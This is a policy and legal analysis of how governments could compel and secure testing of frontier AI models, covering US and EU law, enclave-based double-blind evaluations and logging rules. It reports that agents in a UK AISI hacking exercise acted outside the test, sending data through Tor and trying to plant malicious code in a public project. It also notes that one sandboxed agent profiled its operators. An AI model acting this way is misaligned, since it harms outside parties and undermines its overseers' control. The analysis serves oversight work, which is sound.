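An American court reviewing an order to test an AI model would ask whether Congress authorised it and whether the Constitution allows it. No federal agency is known to have issued such an order, so courts have not had to answer either question.

### Powers that already exist

Because Congress has passed no testing law, officials would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examined whether these statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. It concluded that they could not, but that several laws could support parts of one, including the Defense Production Act, export controls and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

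The FTC can order companies to answer written questions without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots. These orders can obtain documents but not access to a model. The Commerce Department could use export controls to get access, by refusing a developer a licence until it let department staff run tests. That would stretch a law about foreign sales, and the institute notes that the export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download.

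A lawsuit may provide more access to models than any of these. The federal rules of civil procedure let each side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information that the other side holds, and California's courts have a similar rule. The state's lawyers could therefore ask to test the models in their case against OpenAI, and a judge would weigh the value of the test against the burden. But someone has to sue first, usually after the harm has occurred, and the test has to be relevant to the claims.

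### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Title I covers compulsory contracts, Title III covers subsidies and loans, and Title VII covers various other powers, including investigations under section 705. Under that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may demand information and reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property".

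President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The reports had to cover training and security, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order did not name a section of the Act, but the Institute for Law & AI concludes that it rested mainly on section 705. The department said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024.

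This power let officials learn about tests but not run them. Critics still thought it went too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that it stretched the Act beyond its text and history, and an article in Lawfare said that using Title VII to govern frontier models was contrary to the title's intended "marginal role". The Institute for Law & AI found the main public objections weak but conceded that the use was unusual. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence (its last survey of American AI was in 1994), whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely.

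President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. The statute did not change, so a later president could require the reports again.

A government lawyer might argue that section 705 authorises an actual test, by calling a model "property" and the test an "inspection", but a developer would have good reason to resist this argument, and I would not expect a court to accept it easily. The section exists to help the president administer the Act, which is mostly about production. A survey of what American models could do for national defence would fit that purpose better than a safety check, although the same hacking test could be used for both.

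The power may also lapse soon. Congress renews the Act for short periods, and at the start of 2026 it was due to expire on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of the autumn's stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December. The law took effect in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Section 705 lets the president use its powers for two years after the Act ends, but the section is not on the list of provisions exempt from expiry, so a company could argue that it lapses with the rest.

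### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The government has come closest to compelling access to a frontier model in a dispute over contract terms rather than testing. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records his threats that he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

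The second idea would force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards, according to a senior defence official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

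Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the threat probably relied on Title I. The government's power under Title I to have its orders filled first is well established. Its power to make a company accept a new contract, or to allocate the company's services, is much less tested. Much depends on whether officials want an existing product or a new one, because under Commerce Department regulations a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the government could plausibly describe Claude without contractual limits as the same product on different terms, but that a retrained Claude looks much more like a new one.

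The same reasoning suggests that Title I would be a poor tool for testers. It could give them priority access to the API, which they can usually buy anyway. The legal basis weakens as testers seek deeper access, because companies don't sell versions without safety filters or refusal training, and developers of closed models don't offer their weights to customers at all.

Congress may narrow Title I further. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

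Hegseth applied the supply chain label and did not invoke the Defense Production Act, so the courts ruled only on the label. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and broken the procurement statute. The judge also used the threat to invoke the Act as evidence against the government, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

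A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different statute, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). The court found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that statute or the Constitution, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). One judge dissented, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling.

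The California ruling would help a developer that refused a voluntary test if officials punished it for criticising them in public, while the Washington ruling suggests that judges may defer to the government once it cites national security. But both cases concern the government's choice of suppliers, and a statute that compelled testing would raise other constitutional questions.

### Is a test a search?

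The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects companies as well as people. It does not stop a tester from using the public API like any other customer. In Maryland v. Macon (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective who bought magazines in a shop had not conducted a search.

Courts apply a lenient test to agencies' demands for records. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority to ask, that the demand be "not too indefinite" and that the information be "reasonably relevant". Officials did not have to suspect a violation. A demand for the logs of a developer's cyber tests would easily pass this test if a statute authorised it.

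This test applies less clearly to live access to a model. A tester who runs an agent 3,000 times on the company's servers creates new information and may see other data, which looks more like an inspection than a request for documents. The Supreme Court held in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), a workplace safety case, that inspectors usually need a warrant if the owner of a business objects. They can get one without evidence of wrongdoing if they follow a neutral plan for choosing whom to inspect. A rule that officials test every model above a published threshold would seem to qualify as such a plan.

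Congress might prefer to authorize inspections without warrants. New York v. Burger (1987) allowed police to inspect a junkyard without a warrant because dismantling cars was a "closely regulated" business. Even in such a business, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion over when, where and what they search.

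Developers would reply that AI is not closely regulated, and they have a good case. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. The federal government has barely regulated AI models, and a single new statute would be weak evidence of close regulation.

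Two passages in Supreme Court opinions help the government. In Patel, the Court said that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public, which is harder to say of a model that can break into computers. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a mining case, the Court rejected the idea that only old industries can count as closely regulated and so be inspected without a warrant, because that would exclude new and dangerous ones such as nuclear power. No court has decided whether frontier AI counts as closely regulated.

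Congress can avoid the question by following the rest of Patel. Los Angeles had let police demand a hotel's guest records on the spot, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The court struck the rule down because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An AI statute could give developers a few days to challenge a demand before a judge, with no penalty in the meantime. Most developers would probably never do so, and the delay would be short compared with a 20-day evaluation. Officials who feared immediate harm could still rely on the ordinary exception for emergencies.

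Evaluators who work permanently inside a company are harder to fit into this scheme, because a judge can't review each thing they look at. The government would probably have to argue that the industry is closely regulated, or make accepting the evaluators a condition of a licence.

American companies also lack the narrow privilege against self-incrimination that European courts recognise. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that a corporation cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment to withhold its records.

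### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish its safety data and use the data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that the trade secrets in the data were property, but held that whether the government had taken that property depended on when the company submitted the data.

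Between 1972 and 1978, the law required the agency to keep trade secrets confidential, so if the agency published or used data submitted in those years, that could be a taking. After 1978, the law stated in advance what the agency might do with companies' data. Monsanto still submitted data in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim over data from this later period.

A federal appeals court set a stricter limit in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might help public health. The companies already gave the federal government a combined list in confidence. The court held that the Massachusetts law was an unconstitutional taking because publication would destroy their trade secrets, and they got nothing in return except the right to keep selling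 a legal product.

These cases threaten a law on publication much more than a law on testing. A trade secret has value because competitors don't know it. If a tester examines a model and tells nobody outside the agency, the developer keeps its secret and can still sell access to the model, but if officials publish its training methods, the secret is permanently lost. Monsanto also suggests a less obvious limit. A regulator that promised a developer confidentiality and learned a valuable technique from the developer's safety team could face a claim if it then used the technique to help a competitor.

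Two newer cases support developers. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can trade for a company's property. A developer could say the same of selling AI. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the court held that a rule letting union organisers enter farms was a taking, even though the visits were temporary. But it made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit or licence. A confidential model test seems close to that exception, although no court has applied it to model weights.

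A successful takings claim would not usually stop a federal test, because the normal remedy is money. Congress could therefore make testing lawful by paying for any loss, though compensation for a frontier model could be very large.

### Testing, reporting and licensing as questions of speech

The strength of a First Amendment challenge depends on what the law makes the developer do. A duty to let officials test a model is the easiest to defend. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), law schools objected to a law that required them to give military recruiters the same access as other employers as a condition of federal funding for their universities. The Supreme Court held that the law regulated conduct, not speech. Similarly, a developer does not endorse anything by giving testers access to its API.

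An order to retrain the model is easier to challenge. Rozenshtein notes that, if training decisions are editorial choices, forcing a company to remove a model's limits might make the company express values it rejects. This argument is stronger against the Pentagon's demand than against a test, because the Pentagon wanted to use the altered model, whereas only the testers would see a version made for an evaluation.

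A duty to publish opinions about risk is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty to permit testing. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the government has some freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A test score may fit that description, but a judgement that a model's remaining risk is acceptable probably doesn't.

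The most relevant ruling is NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), in which the federal appeals court for California considered a law that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give the state their reports on request. The court found that this duty probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports did not have to be public. But it objected because the reports concerned children's exposure to harmful content, and said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen falls somewhere between these two kinds of report, because the danger comes from information, but the information serves as instructions.

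California's and New York's frontier laws require developers to publish accounts of catastrophic risk, so they are more open to challenge on this point than a confidential test would be. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law takes trade secrets and compels speech. Because the case is about publication, it is unlikely to settle whether officials may test a model in private.

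Requiring a licence before release raises the hardest question, because courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before it happens. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government loosened the rules before the case was resolved. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

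Mark and Scher (2025), of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they also consider limits on releasing open models or on API access to be a prior restraint. These views are compatible if the speech at issue is the text people produce with the model, which Mark and Scher think is likely to be protected. The only related ruling is tentative. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

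If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law would need strict procedures. Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, requires that the censor decide within a short, fixed period, that a court review the decision quickly, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. The last requirement conflicts with licensing, which normally puts the burden on the applicant. Congress would be more likely to win in court with a test for dangerous functions, such as breaking into computers, than with a test of a model's opinions. American courts would almost certainly strike down a requirement like China's that models reach a pass mark for their political answers.

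The informal approvals of summer 2026 may have been legally weaker than a statute would be. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court treated a state commission's "advice" to book distributors as censorship because the distributors could not safely ignore it. OpenAI might have made a similar argument when officials asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, but it complied and did not sue.

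### An order for the weights

Suppose a future statute lets the Commerce Department order developers to provide the weights of a frontier model for 30 days in a government facility. The department sends Corvane, a fictional developer of a coding agent, such an order because it wants to retrain the agent and see which hacking skills emerge. Corvane may object to a judge within ten days and owes no fine until the judge rules. Government staff may not copy the weights out of the facility or share what they learn, and they must delete the weights after the 30 days.

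Corvane argues under the Fourth Amendment that the order seizes its main asset rather than requesting documents. Corvane is right that Morton Salt fits the order badly. But the order has a defined purpose, covers one model and lets a judge review it before Corvane must comply, so it should survive even without relying on Burger. Without the ten days for review, Patel would be a serious obstacle. The judge is most likely to ask why the department can't retrain the agent on Corvane's own machines, and might narrow the order if the department has no answer.

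In its trade-secret claim, Corvane would cite Horne and argue that the government has physically taken its property. But the growers in Horne no longer had their raisins, while Corvane keeps its own copy of the weights and can serve customers throughout. The duty of secrecy also distinguishes its case from Philip Morris. Corvane would probably lose unless the department gave Corvane's methods to a competitor or used the weights for something other than the test.

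If hackers stole the weights from the facility, Corvane might lose billions of dollars, but it could struggle to show that the government had "taken" anything, because courts generally ask whether the loss was the intended or predictable result of official action. Congress could address this by writing a right to compensation into the statute, which would also give the department a strong reason to test on Corvane's machines.

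The First Amendment argument is the weakest one against the order as it stands, because Corvane doesn't have to say anything and can release the agent during the 30 days. If the department also banned the release until the test was over, the order might be a prior restraint, and 30 days without a court's approval might be too long under Freedman. If the department made Corvane publish a statement that the agent was dangerous, it would be compelling Corvane to express an opinion.

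### What federal law would leave to the states

A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, even where Congress does not expressly preempt them. If Congress creates a federal testing power without mentioning state laws, those laws mostly stay in force. To have a state law set aside, a developer would have to show that it could not obey both laws, or that the state law obstructed the federal one. A second test by California would take time and money, but it would not usually make the federal test impossible.

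The president cannot override state law on his own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force has to persuade judges that federal law or the Constitution forbids those laws.

Federal law limits states' power to investigate national banks by leaving the examination of those banks to federal officials. In Cuomo v. Clearing House Association (2009), New York's attorney general had demanded lending records from national banks. The Supreme Court held that the state could not use investigative demands to inspect the banks' records, but could still sue to enforce its fair-lending law. If Congress gave a federal agency the sole right to examine AI developers, California might likewise lose the power to subpoena OpenAI before bringing a case. It could still sue and then ask the judge for access to the model.

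## Protecting models and secrets during testing

During an official test, the developer risks losing control of its model's weights, and the authority risks revealing its test questions to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this as a mutual privacy problem. The test can also harm outsiders if dangerous results leak or an agent escapes.

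### What can go wrong

The most damaging accident would be a theft of the weights, which would harm both the developer and the public. No theft through a government test is publicly known, but two well-known leaks began with copies that developers had given to outsiders. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download it. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a model that Mistral had supplied. A leak from any single test is probably unlikely, but each extra copy adds to the risk.

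Testers can also learn about a model's weights without copying the weights file. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse engineer, and could let someone recover internal parameters or even weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only the API. One layer is not enough to run a model, so copying of the weights file is the greater concern for developers.

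Leaked trade secrets, such as training methods, mostly hurt the developer. Regulators have lost this kind of information before. In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, and documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid vaccine appeared online the next month. Secrets can also leak through experts who test one company's model and may work for a competitor a few months later. This is probably more common than hacking.

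A leak of test results could harm the public more than the developer. Test transcripts may contain a working cyberattack, instructions for making a pathogen, or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The developer can block the prompt once it knows about the leak, but nobody can withdraw the instructions. No such leak from an official AI test seems to be on record. The nearest precedent is the US National Security Agency's loss of hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Attackers used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

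The authority's test questions are the secret most easily leaked, because an ordinary API delivers them to the developer's servers in readable form. Even a well-meaning developer may accidentally include them in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in the training of roughly half of 31 models. Private questions should leak less often than published ones, but when they do, the damage is hard to notice. The authority would keep using a test that no longer worked, and the public would be falsely reassured.

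The best evidence concerns agents that act outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this happened in 10 of 122 runs of the institute's hacking exercise in July. The institute does not call it an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then, an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer had rejected it.

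AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but strangers had been exposed to risk without their consent. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after two months of security changes. A similar pause could deprive a regulator with a single testing team of much of its capacity just when it needed to examine a new model.

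An agent may also learn about the people testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A developer that can read the agent's transcript learns this information too.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain an agent. It recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown, both of which are much less burdensome than a two-month pause.

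### Offices, secure rooms and remote access

The main ways to run a test differ in where the weights are and who can read the questions.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who can read the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | On the developer's machines | Testers and developer | Developer controls the equipment |
| Secure room run by the authority | On the authority's machines | Testers | Creates another copy to steal |
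| Remote interface | On the developer's servers | Testers and developer | Developer can refuse or delay an experiment |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted on a shared machine | Testers | Both sides must trust the chip and the software |

In the first arrangement, testers travel to the company, sign a confidentiality agreement and work on its computers. The weights stay where they are, and the testers can question the engineers in person. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices under an agreement that let the company redact non-public information. An authority with legal powers should not accept such a broad right to redact. Instead, the authority could let the developer object to the release of specific technical secrets and have someone independent settle any dispute.

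A secure room gives the authority more control. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines "clean rooms" as isolated environments where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposure. The developer might deliver the weights on an encrypted disk and load them onto machines with no internet connection. Testers would leave their phones outside, one person from each side would check whatever leaves the room, and the authority would wipe the machines at the end. The paper also describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. A regulator could do the equivalent by keeping people who see one company's methods away from any work that could help its competitors.

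Moving a model's weights to the authority's own hardware for testing can cost more than expected. The authority needs enough specialised chips to run a frontier model at a useful speed, and those chips may sit idle between tests. The authority also takes on most of the responsibility for preventing theft of the weights. Testing in a secure room in the developer's building avoids moving the weights, but the authority then has to check the room for hidden recording equipment.

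Remote access can let testers examine a model's internals without receiving a copy. The tester writes a small program, such as one that records certain activations whenever the model mentions being tested, and the developer's server runs it and returns the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft, software that supports this kind of work by letting researchers propose questions remotely. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, develops it. In an earlier demonstration, the research group EleutherAI hosted the training data of an unpublished language model, and the partners used PySyft to investigate the data without revealing sensitive information.

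Limiting how much a tester may download slows the theft of a model's weights, but it also restricts honest testers. Suppose a developer allows 10 gigabytes a day. A thief would need 100 days to copy a 1,000-gigabyte file of weights. If the model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers at each layer for every token, at two bytes per number, these activations take up 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer. An honest tester could therefore download the activations for only five answers a day. The sensible solution is to analyse the activations on the developer's servers and download only the findings, although the developer can usually read the programs that the tester runs there.

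### Secure hardware and the double-blind trial

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. An authority could use one to test a model without seeing the weights or showing its test questions to the developer.

In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. The chip then produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that this matches the software it expects. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.

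Each side reviews the other's code before the test starts. Either may hide parts that contain trade secrets if an automatic check confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a 2024 rehearsal with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old model, and a five-row sample of a biology dataset. Both were public, so it did not establish whether organisations would trust the method with real secrets, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

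Google DeepMind took that step in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that two outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions about cyberattacks, weapons, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve held by MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

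Trask and colleagues published no scores because the trial was meant to test the procedure. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but took this figure from a 2023 article by the chipmaker Nvidia, not from the trial. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on the same type of chip, in which secure hardware reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. A test that normally runs for 20 days would therefore take about 20.6 days in the first case and nearly 24 in the second, and both delays are tolerable. The bigger burden was the work of lawyers, who had to write agreements, and engineers, who had to review code.

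The technical report discloses gaps in the trial's security. Google could not easily rewrite the model's software to use only open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they got an identical copy, and Google's own service checked the signed fingerprint.

A regulator would find that last arrangement hard to accept. An enclave should be safe unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together to break it, but in this trial the cloud company also owned the model and verified the enclave. AVERI had good reason to go ahead with a first trial between willing partners, but an authority using legal powers should rent the machine from a company with no stake in the result and do its own check of the fingerprint.

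Model size is another obstacle. The trial used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 13 such chips just to hold the weights, and the connections between the chips would need encryption. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet developers' security requirements.

Enclaves do little to contain agents. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own weights or its sandbox, the fingerprint would change and the test would stop. This would not have caught the agents in UK AISI's exercise, because they misused internet access they already had and did not tamper with the institute's systems. A hacking test in an enclave would still need a closed practice network and someone watching it.

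A tester using an ordinary API also has to trust that the developer is running the right model. A dishonest provider could recognise the Commission's account and send its requests to a safer version. *FlashProve-Next* notes that one statistical method for detecting such swaps fails when the provider substitutes 20% of the answers or fewer. A zero-knowledge proof can do better, because it lets the developer prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. But one such method that works on a model with 400 billion weights takes about 72 times as long as the model normally needs to process the prompt.

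Testers could reduce that cost by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a provider swapped the model for 20% of answers, checking 30 random answers would miss every swap only about once in 800 tries (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012). For this to work, the provider would have to commit to one set of weights beforehand and not know which answers the testers would check. The proofs don't hide the questions from a developer that runs the model on its own servers, so they can supplement an enclave but not replace it.

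### Are regulators secure enough?

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights in 2024. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, and level 2 keeps out professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should withstand criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

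Europe's Code of Practice calls for developers to protect their models against outside criminals and insiders, a standard close to RAND's security level 3. An authority that takes a copy of the weights should meet at least the same standard, since a thief will choose the less secure copy. Neither the AI Office nor CAISI appears to have published a rating of its own security on RAND's scale.

Comparable bodies have a mixed security record. The European Medicines Agency lost confidential company files. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, although the weakness was in Microsoft's service. UK AISI noticed its agents' activity late but contained it within about an hour of noticing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre then helped the institute improve its defences.

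Developers' security is not perfect either, as the summer's incidents showed, and an intelligence agency may well protect a model better than the company that built it. But developers may hesitate to give such an agency a model with the safeguards removed, because the agency has a use for hacking tools. A civilian regulator has less of a conflict of interest but probably weaker defences. Until it shows that it meets level 3, it should test models on the developer's machines and take a copy only when there is no other way.

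### Switching off the logs

Article 2(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission have providers stop logging its requests during testing. Uuk called this "welcome and proportionate" because a provider that records the requests can study them and adapt its model to the test. Google and its partners had previously relied on similar arrangements, in which the developer promised by contract not to keep the questions.

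The rule has a serious drawback, because security staff use logs to notice intruders. Suppose a criminal steals the Commission's login to a version of Corvane's coding agent without safety filters. Corvane, the invented developer, would normally see that someone had logged in from an unfamiliar place and was asking for malware all night. With logging off, it might notice only that its servers were busy. The Commission's own logs would not help, because the thief's requests would never pass through the Commission's systems.

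Because Article 2(3) applies only "to the extent necessary", it leaves room for several compromises.

Corvane could keep a record of when each request arrived, which account and network address sent it, and how much data went back, but discard the text. An automatic alarm could then cut off an unknown address or an unusually large download. The record would still reveal something about the test. For example, 3,000 runs of 200 requests each would look like a test of an agent. But Corvane would not learn the questions, and this small disclosure seems worth accepting to detect a stolen login.

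A full record would still be useful after an accident. The Commission and Corvane could appoint a security company to hold it. The company would be allowed to warn both sides of an intrusion, but not to show Corvane the questions. It would need strong security because its files would contain the Commission's tests and any dangerous answers. It should have no other business with Corvane.

Alternatively, Corvane could store the full log in encrypted form, with a key split between itself and the Commission so that neither could open it alone. They would open it only if they suspected a theft or needed to investigate an escape. Each entry could include a fingerprint of the previous one, which would expose any later attempt to delete or change an entry. However, Corvane's server has the questions in plain text before it encrypts them, so Corvane could secretly keep a copy unless the model runs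 in an enclave.

It would probably be best for the provider to keep a basic record and a third party to keep a full one. The Commission could require both in its access decision without changing the regulation. If Corvane had offered one of these alternatives, the Commission would find it harder to defend in court a decision to switch off every log.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, inspections and investigations. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. The "strictly necessary" limit gives a provider another ground for objecting to a demand for a copy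 of its weights.

The European Commission's implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and it may end the appointment if those arrangements prove inadequate. Experts must also follow the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, even after their work ends.

Under the regulation, a provider's outside lawyers and technical specialists who read the unredacted file in a fine case must tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor within three years. Articles 3 and 4 contain no such duty for the experts who test the model, although they may learn more valuable secrets. Extending the reporting duty to them would be simple and would not stop anyone from changing jobs.

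Article 78 does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and it does not protect trade secrets where EU law allows their disclosure, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. These exceptions are sensible because a regulator that found a dangerous flaw in a model used by hospitals would need to be able to warn them, though it should describe the danger without publishing the attack.

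If the Commission leaked a secret through a serious breach of its duties, the provider could sue the EU for damages. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half the losses of an informant, Stanley Adams, after it carelessly passed on confidential documents from which his former employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, identified him. But proving how stolen weights got out could be very difficult, and damages would not recover the weights.

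It is doubtful whether Article 78 would stop a provider from using questions it had seen during an official test. The Code of Practice restricts how signatories may use outside evaluators' questions, but any access decision would benefit from a clear ban on training on the Commission's questions.

### When several governments want the same model

A developer that sells worldwide could face demands from the EU, the United States and other governments in the same month. If five authorities each wanted 20 working days with a model, testing in turn would take 100 working days. They could test at the same time, but the developer's engineers would still have to answer five sets of questions and arrange access five times.

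Duplicate copies of the weights are a worse problem than duplicate paperwork. If each of the five authorities keeps a copy and has an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one loses its copy that year is nearly 10%. This is a strong argument for a shared test on the developer's machines, but not for exempting the developer from tests.

So far the burden is mostly a prediction, because few governments can compel access and the EU has not announced an evaluation. The British and American institutes have already shared some of the work. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of that year they had together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking capabilities of a newer model, Kimi K3.

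Joint testing lets one team set up access to the model while each government contributes questions. Secure hardware could eventually let several governments submit tests to the same enclave without showing them to the developer or to one another. That would be useful to the United States, whose main hacking benchmark is classified.

Mutual recognition would go further, because one authority would accept another's result without taking part in the testing. The EU and the United States already do this for most inspections of factories that make human medicines. Those inspectors work to similar written standards, which AI testers mostly lack. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of government institutes, including those of the EU, Britain and the United States, completed its first guidance on good practice in July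 2026. Besides common methods, an authority would need to know how much access the other had and how hard its testers had tried.

European law limits how far the Commission could rely on a foreign result. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately, so a worrying British result could lead it to open its own evaluation. But the Commission seems to need an evaluation under Article 92 before it can demand better safeguards, so formally taking part in a joint test would be safer than adopting another government's findings afterwards.

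Some tests will remain national because some harms are local. Singapore's institute wrote its questions around local harms, which another country's test might have missed. But a model's ability to break into a computer is much the same from country to country, so governments have little reason to measure it separately.
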